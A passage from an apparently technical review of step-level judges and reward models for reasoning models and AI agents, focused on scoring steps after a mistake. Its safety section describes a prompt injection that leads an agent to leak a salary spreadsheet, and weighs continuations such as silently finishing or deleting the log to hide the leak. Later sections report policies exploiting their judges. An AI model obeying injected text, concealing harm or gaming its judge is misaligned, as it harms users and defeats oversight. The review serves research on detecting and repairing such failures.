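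The test used the same kinds of failures as the training, so more varied failures may be harder to fix. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations that arose from robots' own failures in simulation. On one set of tasks, a policy that succeeded 97.6% of the time from a normal start recovered in only 15.6% of these situations. Adding recovery demonstrations to the training raised this to 17.8%. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points across two policies and four sets of tasks.

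These results fit the theory behind DAgger, but they provide little evidence about how often reward models go wrong, because a reward model only has to recognise that a movement worked, whereas a policy has to produce it. A policy that never recovers can still affect a reward model indirectly, since a reward model trained on that policy's runs will have no recoveries to learn from.

### What carries over to judges of text

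Time-based labels never fall, so a mistake still gets credit. The monotone labels used for reasoning have the opposite problem, because they never rise after a mistake, even when a later step repairs it.

Robot tasks differ mainly in that physical progress is often visible in the current state. After the screw slips, the camera may show an empty gripper and a loose screw, much as it did before the first grasp. Every successful demonstration includes a similar scene, so a judge that relied on the current image could give a sensible score without having trained on drops. In the pens run, by contrast, someone would have to repeat the subtraction to see that 37 is wrong.

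Images don't always reveal the state, though. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call progress "latent and history-dependent" in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. When a robot has to move several identical objects, picking up the second can look just like picking up the first. An object may also hide the part of the scene that matters. A judge of text has an advantage here because it can reread every step the policy wrote.

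Visible failures are also easier to label. Nie and colleagues took about a minute per task to mark the events in five flawed robot runs. But even the expert annotators of *ProcessBench* often disagreed about faulty solutions to hard problems. The robot results are encouraging evidence that recovery labels are useful, but getting such labels for reasoning would probably take more effort than those results suggest.

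## Judging agents that are compromised or already acting unsafely

A robot assembling an airplane has to pick up a screw it drops before it can finish, but leaking a confidential file doesn't stop an office agent from doing the rest of its work perfectly. A judge that scores progress towards the user's goal may therefore give high scores to an agent that has just done serious harm, and low scores to steps that would limit the damage.

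### Three unsafe states

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the agent treats them as if they came from the user. A good next step is to drop the attacker's goal, return to the user's task and tell the user what the agent found. A judge can err by flagging every step after the hostile text, including those that serve the user, or by approving a well-formed email or payment that only the attacker wanted. Hostile text in the history doesn't make a run unsafe by itself. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) allow that a run can remain safe if the agent recognises the danger and handles it correctly.

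A reasoning model can also turn towards a harmful answer in its reasoning, before it has given one. Nothing outside the text has changed yet, so the model has nothing to undo and only has to reconsider, then decline or offer safe help. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calls a question about fooling a breathalyser "a bit concerning", talks itself into helping, then changes its mind and refuses. A judge would approve the shift towards helping if it relied on the early remark, and would reject the refusal if it never raised a score after that shift.

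Finally, the agent may already have deleted, bought or published something without permission. It should stop, undo what it can, tell the user, and ask before attempting any risky repair. Repairs are hard to judge because they can look like new offences. For example, withdrawing a message is a deletion, and the user never asked the agent to change who can open a file. A judge can also wrongly approve competent work that leaves the harm in place.

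### The forwarded file

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the salary spreadsheet to an outside address, and the agent obeys by sending a link that opens the file. It could now continue in three ways. The chances in this table are invented.

| Continuation | Are the steps correct? | Chance that the user gets the summary | Chance that the user learns of the leak in time to act |
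|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of them | – | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Finish the summary and say nothing | Yes, taken one at a time | 1.00 (+0.05) | 0.10 (−0.20) |
| Revoke access, report the leak and ask how to proceed | Yes | 0.90 (−0.05) | 1.00 (+0.70) |
| Delete the log of the forwarding | They work, but nobody asked for them | 0.95 (0) | 0.01 (−0.29) |

Scoring steps for correctness barely distinguishes an agent that discloses a problem from one that stays silent. *AgentProcessBench* restores credit to steps that don't depend on an error, which is sensible after a mistyped search. In this case, that rule would give full credit to an agent that says nothing, because the rest of the summary doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

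Scoring actions by progress on the user's task gives a worse ranking, with staying silent first, deleting the log second and reporting the leak last. A search or training run that used these scores would steer the agent away from reporting the leak.

Adding a safety score helps if it has enough weight. With a weight of w on the last column, silence scores 0.05 − 0.20w and reporting scores −0.05 + 0.70w, so reporting wins when w exceeds about 0.11. But the required weight depends on the task. If the summary had only a 0.5 chance of success and reporting the leak ended the job, silence would gain 0.5 and reporting would lose 0.5. Reporting would then win only if w exceeded about 1.1, ten times the earlier threshold.

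*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade by requiring the agent to have mitigated the harm as far as possible by the end of the run, and comparing only runs that meet this condition. Of the three continuations, only revoking access and reporting qualifies. The agent can still write the summary afterwards.

This condition also covers a case missed by the earlier definition of recovery, which depends on whether the policy can still do the task properly. The agent can still do the task after the leak, so under that definition it would have nothing to recover from. But requiring full restoration would be too strict, because the outsider may already have copied the file. A judge should be able to credit containment even when the agent can't restore the earlier state.

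A judge that reads only the request and the final reply, like the one in Mohammadi's tests, would miss the silent continuation. If 5% of runs contained a fault, only about 9% of that judge's flags would be correct. A judge has to see the agent's actions, and the deleted log may be part of the record it needs.

### What people want from a repair

Li and colleagues also asked people to choose between repair plans. From the reasons 20 people gave, they identified eight qualities of a good plan: thoroughness, focus on the core problem, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a repeat, avoidance of new harm, clear communication, and respect for the user's choices. They then collected comparisons of 1,130 pairs, in which people generally preferred quick, targeted plans to thorough ones. Communication and the user's choices mattered more in some sensitive settings, such as mental health support.

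One of their test cases closely resembles the forwarded-file case. An agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. It then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right place and explains the error. Deleting the message is part of a good repair, but a judge that scored the deletion by itself could easily confuse it with deleting the log in the earlier example, which hides the harm.

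People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two annotators rated each of 130 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If they chose each plan about half the time, they agreed on only about 58% of pairs. A judge trained on these comparisons therefore learns from very noisy labels. But both plans in each pair were attempts to repair the harm, which makes the disagreement less worrying. People may agree much more readily that reporting a leak is better than hiding it.

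Even with these labels, a small reward model improved the repairs. In a test on 50 tasks that start from a harmful state, it chose among ten written plans for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agent carried out the chosen plan. Using a statistical model of people's comparisons, the researchers estimate that people would prefer the result to the same agent's unaided repair 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when GPT-4.1 chose the plan using a written list of the eight qualities.

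This is encouraging evidence that a judge can learn to rank repairs, but it is limited because the agent had information about the harm from the start, and the reward model compared written plans instead of scoring each action. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would reject a plan to conceal the harm.

### Verdicts on whole runs

Most early tests of safety judges asked for one verdict per run. *R-Judge* (2024) gave 11 language models records of agents' interactions and asked them to identify safety risks. It found their awareness of risk "far from perfect". Training on safety judgments helped considerably, but simple changes to the prompt did not.

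*ATBench* (2026) also labels each run safe or unsafe and gives the type of risk, but it does not label individual steps. Its runs are long, and some dangers take effect only after a delay. A successor, *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), extends the task to two newer agent systems.

A single safe-or-unsafe verdict is useful for finding runs that need investigation, but it reveals little about recovery. The agent leaked the spreadsheet in all three continuations, so "unsafe" is a reasonable label for each. A judge could score perfectly on a benchmark that uses only these labels while treating disclosing the leak and concealing it as equally bad.

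### Verdicts on single steps

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, which tests judges on individual tool calls. The judge receives the user's request, the history and the proposed call, and rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe before it runs. The part of the benchmark that uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with prompt injections, contains 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones.

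The table gives results for several judges. The share of safe calls flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. A "controversial" verdict counts as a flag in every row except the second.

| Judge | Unsafe calls flagged | Safe calls flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, "controversial" counted as safe | 99% | 21% | 84.9% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 97% | 54% | 60.9% |
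| Qwen3Guard-8B | 2% | 1% | 70.6% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% | 91.7% |

A judge that approved everything would be 71% accurate, well above GPT-4o's accuracy under the stricter rule. Mou and colleagues conclude that hostile text in the history is often enough to make a judge flag a harmless call. This error resembles that of a step judge that rejects every step after a mistake. But the safe calls probably include some from before the hostile text arrived and some from runs in which the agent ignored it, so the false alarms don't measure errors in judging recovery.

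Qwen3Guard has the opposite problem. Its developers designed it to recognise harmful content in text, and an email to the wrong person may contain nothing harmful. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard for this task. It also has to judge whether the call is connected to an attack, which probably helps it separate the two cases.

An agent can often return to the user's task after planning a harmful call, if the system lets it continue. When TS-Guard's flags ended the run, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 20.8% of the users' tasks in AgentDojo. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's explanation and could choose another action, it completed 42.8%. Attackers achieved their goals about 1% of the time either way, compared with 56% without a guard.

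The explanation seems to matter. On another benchmark with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent saw only TS-Guard's safety rating, and 7% when it saw the full explanation. In both cases, the guard intervened before the call ran, so the experiments show agents abandoning a bad plan, not recovering after they have already forwarded the file.

Newer judges do much better on AgentDojo. Zheng and colleagues compared several on both kinds of benchmark, including their own 4-billion-parameter guard, StepGuard. The first three columns of results are for whole runs and the last two are for single calls.

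| Judge | R-Judge | ASSE Security | ATBench | TS-Bench, injected instructions | TS-Bench, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 91.3% | 65.9% | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.2% | 92.6% | 63.5% | 94.6% | 71.3% |
| StepGuard | 89.2% | 88.6% | 71.2% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| TS-Guard | 78.6% | 79.2% | 56.6% | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 88.7% | 71.7% | 61.9% | 53.7% | 51.2% |

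If GPT-5.4 judged the same 1,220 AgentDojo calls, its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about 8% of the safe calls. Excessive suspicion after an injection may therefore be mostly a weakness of older or smaller judges. ATBench remains difficult, since a judge that flagged almost nothing still scored 53%.

A model that judges whole runs well may still judge individual steps poorly. AgentDoG did nearly as well as the best judges on R-Judge but scored close to 50% on single calls. In a separate breakdown, it correctly labelled 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones.

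Small changes in this balance can matter a lot to users. During reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was currently judging less accurately. Compared with ordinary training, this raised StepGuard's accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The agents it guarded completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks instead of 85.3%, but successful attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

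### The missing comparison

None of these evaluations appears to report accuracy separately for steps before and after the first unsafe one, so we don't know whether the best safety judges would approve the agent's attempt to revoke access, or how often they would approve its silence.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest by measuring when a judge reacts. It uses 9,429 runs by programming agents and measures how often, in the faulty runs that a judge detects, the alert comes within a few steps of the point where the run went wrong. A guard with 847 text-matching rules detected 86% of the faulty runs, but only 23% of those alerts came within that window, which was no better than random timing. A late alert could do extra harm if it stopped an agent just as the agent was about to revoke access. But this measure doesn't show whether the judge scores later steps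 correctly.

StepGuard's training data has a gap much like the one in PRM800K. For each unsafe run, a program goes back to just before the first unsafe action and writes two safe alternatives. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other, it recognises the risk and continues safely. In the salary spreadsheet example, the agent would either refuse to forward the spreadsheet or ignore the hidden instruction and finish the summary. Neither alternative contains a leak, so the guard never learns what a good step looks like after a leak.

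Researchers could partly fill the gap with TS-Bench by grouping its safe calls according to whether an earlier call in the same run was unsafe. But its labels record whether a call would create a risk if it ran, so silently continuing to the next supplier's email would probably count as safe. A better test would start from the same harmful state and compare repairs, silent continuations and attempts at concealment. Its labels would need to cover what the agent has failed to do as well as what it does.

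### Training models to leave unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models often continue in the direction their reasoning started. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of a weak model's reasoning about harmful requests and made stronger models continue from them. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%.

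The RECAP training method makes recovery necessary for a high reward. For half of the safety-related prompts, the model has to continue from up to 500 words of bad reasoning, which leans towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides this reasoning and gives a good answer, and training applies only to the words the model writes itself.

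The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, uses the same prompts here without planted reasoning.

| Training | Safe answers to harmful requests | The same, with unsafe reasoning planted | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | Helpfulness on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
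| DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

The gain on disguised requests suggests that practice at recovery also helps when the model goes wrong by itself, because that test contained no planted reasoning. Helpfulness improved too, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse.

A policy apparently needs training on both on-track and post-error prefixes. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead of unsafe reasoning, the model became less safe than with ordinary DAPO, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the planted text. Planting unsafe reasoning in every harmful prompt gave the model no practice at starting safely, so it worked less well than planting it in some prompts.

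Self-ReSET uses the model's own unsafe reasoning, so it resembles DAgger more closely:

1. The model reasons about a prompt while a guard labels each *token*, a word or piece of a word.
2. If two tokens in a row get an unsafe label, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the prefix.
3. The model later restarts from the stored prefix 16 times.
4. Each attempt at a harmful request earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe, and 0 otherwise. For harmless requests, the answer must also not be a refusal.
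5. New prefixes replace the oldest ones, so the stored errors keep up with the model.

After this training, Qwen3-8B answered disguised harmful requests safely 95.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% after DAPO and 80.2% after RECAP. The comparison with RECAP is less certain because Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description.

Recovery became harder as the unsafe prefix grew longer. The safety score of Qwen3-8B trained with Self-ReSET fell from 88% after a 50-token prefix to 81% after the full unsafe reasoning. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 75% to 40%. Other training methods did worse at every length. A judge that gave all unsafe prefixes the same low chance of recovery would be badly wrong for some policies and prefix lengths.

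Unlike bonuses for corrections, neither method rewards a model for going wrong on purpose, because a safe answer earns no more after unsafe reasoning than after safe reasoning.

### The judges behind the rewards

Both methods largely avoid the problem of judging steps after a mistake, because the reward depends only on the request and the final answer, not on whether a particular thought was a sound correction. An unsafe prefix can mislead the judge only by changing the answer, for instance if a refusal repeats some of the harmful details.

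RECAP's safety rewards came from Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. Peng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three people on 250 answers and found good agreement (kappa 0.80). Its overall safety scores were also within half a point of the human ones for both DAPO and RECAP. But the answers came from the ordinary versions of two benchmarks, apparently without planted reasoning, so the comparison didn't directly test how well Granite Guardian judges recovered runs.

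Self-ReSET used Qwen3Guard-Gen to judge final answers during training. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking this judge's accuracy on recovered runs, but they measured the results with a different judge, Llama Guard 3. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the judge that rewarded it.

The researchers checked the guard that selects the unsafe prefixes against GPT-4o's verdicts on 2,935 prefixes. They describe false alarms as rare because 94.2% of the guard's flags were correct. That figure is high mainly because about 88% of the prefixes were unsafe. The published counts imply that the guard flagged 104 of roughly 340 safe prefixes, or about 30%. It also missed 904 of roughly 2,590 unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy was 65.7%, while a guard that flagged every prefix would have reached about 88%.

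The false alarms probably do little damage, since restarting from a safe prefix is much like ordinary training. The missed unsafe prefixes, which may include the subtler cases, matter more because the model never practises recovering from them. In a test where the planted reasoning gradually makes a harmful request look more acceptable, two models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time when trained with Self-ReSET, compared with 2% and 10.5% when trained with RECAP.

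Rewarding only the final answer would not be enough for the agent that forwarded the salary spreadsheet. It could write an excellent summary, say nothing about the leak and receive the full reward. Training an agent to disclose and repair harm requires a judge that can score the agent's actions after the harm has occurred, and the evaluations of safety judges provide the least evidence about this ability.

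## Training judges on states that follow a mistake

The most direct way to improve a judge's scores after mistakes is to train it on prefixes that follow mistakes. The training could follow DAgger, which runs the learner, labels the states it reaches, and retrains it. Several groups have built parts of such a loop, but many of their experiments train policies, so the evidence for training judges this way is partly indirect.

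### A loop for judges

Adapted to a judge, the loop works like this:

1. Run the current policy and keep each complete trajectory, including everything after the first mistake.
2. Choose prefixes to label, making sure that some follow a mistake and some follow a repair.
3. Have an expert label them under one written rule, such as error propagation and cessation.
4. Add the labels to the earlier data and retrain the judge on the whole set.
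5. Use the new judge to guide a search or train the policy, then return to step 1 of this list.

The expert's job is easier here than in ordinary DAgger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering two questions in each state: "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, what the learner should have done. Training a judge requires only the first answer, so at step 2 of the pens run, the expert has to see that 37 is wrong but doesn't have to write a better step.

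A judge may also need fewer rounds than an imitator. If it only ranks finished runs, its scores don't affect what the policy writes, so one round is enough until the policy changes. It needs more rounds when it guides a search or trains the policy. DAgger's guarantee covers an imitator's performance over a whole run, so it does not automatically apply to a judge.

Labels for the chance of success go out of date as the policy improves, so developers should drop or redo the old ones in step 4, especially for prefixes that contain a mistake.

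### Who can be the expert

People can apply a subtle labeling rule, but they are slow and often disagree about steps after an error. Labels from a stronger model are cheaper, although the judge may learn that model's biases. Sampling completions avoids disagreements over labeling conventions because it measures the chance of success, but the measurement is accurate only if the completer recovers from mistakes about as often as the policy does.

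For agents, checks in the environment, such as running a program's tests after each edit, can replace the expert. These checks also have to cover hidden changes, as they do in Bang and colleagues' test of whether a desktop agent has recovered.

Xie and colleagues also use a judge to correct its own training labels. After filtering out completions that openly revise a step, they retrain their PRM over several rounds and adjust labels that its predictions strongly contradict. They argue that few bad labels remain after the filtering, so a strong disagreement more often means a bad label than a bad prediction. This is reasonable for common kinds of steps but risky for repairs. A judge that had learned to reject everything after a mistake would contradict the label "right" on step 4 of the pens run, and the next round would train it on its own error.

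### Loops that stop at the first error

PRM800K was built in 2023 using much of this loop, including retraining between rounds and a focus on wrong solutions that looked convincing, but its labels stopped at the first mistake.

*OPV* (2025), which checks long reasoning, follows the same pattern, with the updated verifier selecting solutions for the next round after each round of human labelling. The labellers mark where the error is and briefly explain it. In reinforcement learning, the verifier gets a large penalty only if it calls a right solution wrong or a wrong one right. Otherwise, its reward shrinks exponentially with the distance between the error it names and the real one. On the pens run, a verifier that named step 3 would still earn some reward, and what it said about steps 4 and 5 would not affect that reward.

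More rounds of this kind train the judge on the policy's newest first mistakes, but not on recoveries from them.

### Labels from the outcomes of whole runs

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, runs a loop that does cover later steps. The system is called AgentPRM, like the separate one by Xi and colleagues. Each round has three stages:

1. The policy attempts each task several times.
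2. Every action gets a label equal to the average later reward of the runs that shared the same history and took that action. The judge trains on these labels.
3. The policy trains on the judge's scores, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, because the judge has only seen that policy's runs.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the judge were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters. Each of the three rounds used 10,000 runs and no human step labels. In the last column, a judge chose among 16 possible actions at every turn.

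| Policy | Success alone | Success with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

From the second row on, the judge had trained on the previous policy's runs. It still helped, most of all after round 1, when it raised the number of solved games from 99 to 113 out of 134. A judge trained on labels that are one round old can still rank actions usefully, at least in this game.

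The policy eventually exploited the judge. In one training run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the judge's scores kept rising. Choudhury found that retraining the judge reduced this problem and allowed further gains.

The labels are probably noisiest after mistakes, because fewer runs share the same history as a game goes on and an unusual detour may occur only once. The label for that detour then depends on a single outcome, even if the real chance of success from there is 0.40. Choudhury doesn't report the judge's accuracy on such states separately.

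The method in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels every prefix of a solution with that solution's final outcome. In the pens run, all five prefixes get a 1, including the one that ends with the wrong subtraction. The 1 records that the run ended well, not that step 2 is right. If 40% of runs with that slip end well, the score that best fits all of them is 0.40, and after the recheck it is 0.97. Labeling the whole run takes one check of the final answer, whereas eight completions per step would require 40 completions.

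However, the choice of training examples distorts these chances. To build the initial training set, Gao and colleagues keep one right and one wrong solution per problem. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this balancing divides the odds of success after every prefix by p/(1 − p). For the pens problem, p is 0.9, so the odds are divided by 9. An ideal judge would then score the prefix after step 2 at 0.07 instead of 0.40, and the prefix after step 4 at 0.78 instead of 0.97. Prefixes of the same problem keep their order, but their scores no longer match success rates. The training loss also pushes the scores for successful and failed runs further apart, and Gao and colleagues do not treat the scores as calibrated probabilities.

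Training on every prefix helped small judges most. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters reached an F1 of 39.1 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 25.4 for a similar model trained only on the total score of each solution. With 8 billion parameters, F1 rose from 42.2 to 45.6, but best-of-N accuracy hardly changed. *ProcessBench* doesn't test anything after the first error, so these results don't show whether the judge scores repairs well.

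Gao and colleagues keep retraining the judge on the current policy's runs during reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 36.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.5% when it trained on final answers alone. In the VPPO experiments, adding average PRM scores to the reward made policies worse. Gao and colleagues instead reward changes in the score from one prefix to the next, which may explain part of the difference in results.

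### Labels without hindsight

An expert who sees the whole run may label a mistake that nobody could have noticed at the time. The judge then has to learn a label that the prefix doesn't support. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when training coding agents. Its teacher model reads only the prefix and decides whether it shows a deviation that the agent can still repair. If so, the teacher names the mistaken assumption and a direction for the repair. *RIPPLE* uses complete runs only to find places worth labelling.

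The teacher is a kind of step judge, and it lost little accuracy when it couldn't use the rest of the run. Its F1 for finding where recovery should begin was 0.86, compared with 0.90 for a version given the whole run. When it scanned runs with no indication of where to look, its F1 was 0.84.

The labels then determine the agent's rewards. The researchers separately assess when the agent stops to reflect, what it diagnoses and whether its next edits help. To assess the edits, they run tests before and after and use a model to judge whether the agent's repair caused any change. When a run succeeds, only the sound parts of a recovery get credit, and when it fails, only the unsound parts are penalized.

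When a run recovers from a mistake and then fails for another reason, VPPO penalises the correction along with the mistakes. The rule in *RIPPLE* addresses this weakness by giving a sound correction no penalty.

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, a 27-billion-parameter agent improved from 50.8% to 57.3%. It reached 54.5% with rewards for the final result alone. When the researchers rewarded the same passages but shuffled the labels among them, it reached 55.2%, so the content of the labels mattered. The gain on the easier SWE-bench Verified was 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

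This training helped most on 248 test prefixes that contained enough evidence to diagnose the fault and left the agent time to repair the program. The success rate rose by 20.4 points on those prefixes, and by 1.7 to 5.8 points in the other three groups, where one or both conditions were not met. A judge's training set should also include prefixes from which the agent cannot recover, because a low score is correct for them.

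Poor guidance can be worse than none. Starting from the same states, agents recovered 62.9% of the time with their own diagnosis, 39.8% without it, and 25.6% with a fluent but misleading diagnosis.

### Where the mistakes should come from

A program can easily insert faults into good runs and record exactly where each one is. But inserted faults often differ from an agent's own. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 619 failures of six agents that operate desktop computers. Planning and perception errors, such as using records from the wrong year, caused 57.3% of the failures. Errors in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click, caused 19.1%, but Hu and colleagues estimate that such errors make up 71.2% of those in GUI-Reflection, an earlier data set with injected errors.

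The delay before a mistake shows also differs. The median delay was 17 steps for the agents' own errors, while in GUI-Reflection every correction comes immediately after the error. A judge trained on those examples never has to connect a strange result with a decision made many steps earlier. This may be one reason the phone reward models in *AndroidFlux*, which learned from altered actions, did so much worse on agents' own mistakes.

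Laskey and colleagues try to make artificial errors resemble real ones. DART works in rounds:

1. A supervisor demonstrates the task while a program adds noise to the controls.
2. The robot trains on all the demonstrations so far.
3. The program compares the robot's chosen controls with the supervisor's in the recorded states.
4. It gives the noise the same pattern as those differences, scaled to the error expected from the finished robot, and returns to step 1.

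If the robot's errors are mostly sideways, the noise is mostly sideways too. It pushes left and right equally often, so the supervisor shows how to steer back from both sides. Adding noise is also safer than letting a poorly performing robot act. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's total reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned 80% less than the supervisor.

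For reasoning, a developer could measure which mistakes a policy makes, then have a stronger model make them at the same rate and repair them. The analogy is loose. Unlike a steering error, misreading a question has no size or direction, so the developer would have to imitate kinds of mistakes. DART also deliberately stays close to good behaviour, whereas a judge has to score runs that have moved far from it.

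The policy's own failures are the most faithful source of states that follow a mistake. For text, copying the prefix restores the whole state, but restoring an agent's state takes more work. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) runs coding agents in virtual machines, saves the machine at the end of each attempt, and restores it if the attempt failed. Hu and colleagues instead replay the recorded actions up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error. They had to switch off automatic updates and notifications so that the same actions would lead to the same state.

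### Are recoveries better than more successes?

Hu and colleagues tested whether recovery data help simply because they are more data. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model on either 8,577 recoveries or successful runs of the same tasks with the same total number of tokens. Each recovery starts from an agent's own error and ends with a completed task. The model wrote many of the recoveries with hints about the error, and the researchers then removed the hints so that it would learn to notice errors without help.

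In the table, full completion means at least one success in three attempts. The last column uses MyPCBench, the desktop benchmark that supplied the original tasks.

| Training data | Notices the earlier error | Partial score after an error | Full completion after an error | Full completion from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
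| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

This is good evidence that a model learns something from recoveries that it doesn't learn from successful runs, even on tasks with a clean start. Part of the difference may come from a teacher model, which wrote up to 39% of the recoveries after the model's own attempts had failed. Full recovery remained very rare.

Agents that noticed an earlier error usually still failed. Averaged over the six original agents, runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Remarks about an error would therefore be a weak sign of success for a judge to reward.

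The advantage was smaller in mathematics. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut failed solutions off halfway, had the model continue each one five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6,000 of these scored 37.5% on AIME 2025 and 47.8% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. When trained on 6,000 ordinary correct solutions instead, it scored 34.7% and 46.7%.

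Nobody checked that the first halves contained a mistake. Many probably did, since Liu and colleagues found that the first error came, on average, about a third of the way through a wrong solution. The failed solutions also came from problems that were harder for the model, so difficulty could explain part of the gain.

*ReTerm* tests whether practising on recent failures helps during reinforcement learning. Each update combines eight groups of ordinary attempts with two groups that restart from a saved failure. The program uses the newest failures first and discards the oldest, so the saved failures change as the policy does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the agent reached 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for standard reinforcement learning. The percentages are consistent with a set of 89 tasks, so the difference is about six tasks. The prompt tells the agent that its previous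 attempt failed, so it practises repairing errors more than noticing them.

All three comparisons train policies, so they only indirectly support training judges on states that follow a mistake. In the closest test on judges, by Yang and colleagues, labels after the first mistake gave little advantage in choosing solutions when the number of labels was equal.

### Judges that report their own uncertainty

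A judge that cannot score repairs well would do less harm if it could signal this. Li and colleagues, in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a judge called BetaPRM to give two numbers for each prefix. The first, μ, is its estimate of the chance of success. The second, κ, describes how firmly it holds that estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible chances from 0 to 1, whose standard deviation is

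σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

When μ = 0.2, σ is 0.04 for κ = 99 and 0.20 for κ = 3. The training data record how many of 16 completions succeeded from each prefix. A narrow curve far from the observed share of successes produces a large loss, so the judge learns to widen the curve when its estimates are often far off.

When picking from 16 solutions, BetaPRM chose better ones than a standard PRM did, with average gains of 1.3 to 3.4 points. Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to save computation. Their program stops early if one solution is clearly ahead. Otherwise, it cuts another promising solution at a doubtful step and writes new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly.

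Their main experiments don't show whether σ rises after a mistake. In principle it should, if the training data include such prefixes and the judge can't distinguish those that will recover from those that won't. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking prefixes succeed 15 times out of 16 and the other half only once in 16. The judge's best estimate is μ = 0.5, and matching the spread of the true chances requires a very wide curve, with a κ of only about 0.3.

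If the training data stop at the first mistake, however, the loss doesn't train the judge to widen its curve on later steps, so it could be confidently wrong there. Choudhury found a similar problem after training several judges on different parts of the data to detect when the policy was exploiting them. All the judges' scores rose together during training. Judges that lack the same kind of example may agree and still be wrong.

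Even a good estimate of uncertainty can make recovery harder if a program uses it as a penalty. Suppose the judge gives a repaired run a μ of 0.60 and a σ of 0.20, and a wrong run a μ of 0.50 and a σ of 0.05. Ranking by μ puts the repaired run first. Ranking by μ − σ, one form of the cautious scores that Li and colleagues use, gives 0.40 and 0.45, which puts the wrong run first. Getting more evidence about the uncertain run, through further completions or a stronger judge, would be better than penalizing it.

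Abstaining has a similar limit. In the earlier example of 20-step runs, a judge that did not score any step after the first mistake would be wrong on only 2% of the steps it scored, but it would leave 36% of all steps unscored, rising to 80% in 100-step runs. Abstention is probably more useful inside the training loop, where it can help select the prefixes that an expert should label next.

### What the extra data cost

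Labels for steps after a mistake can be ambiguous. When people checked the labels in *RIPPLE*, kappa was 0.81 for where recovery should begin, 0.76 for the diagnosis and 0.73 for whether the agent's actions had helped. Agreement was fairly good, but it was lowest on the last question, which is the one a judge of repairs most needs to answer.

Some random label noise may be tolerable. When Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of their training labels at random, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell by only 1.2 points. A rule that always marks repairs as wrong would probably do more damage, because its errors are systematic and don't average out.

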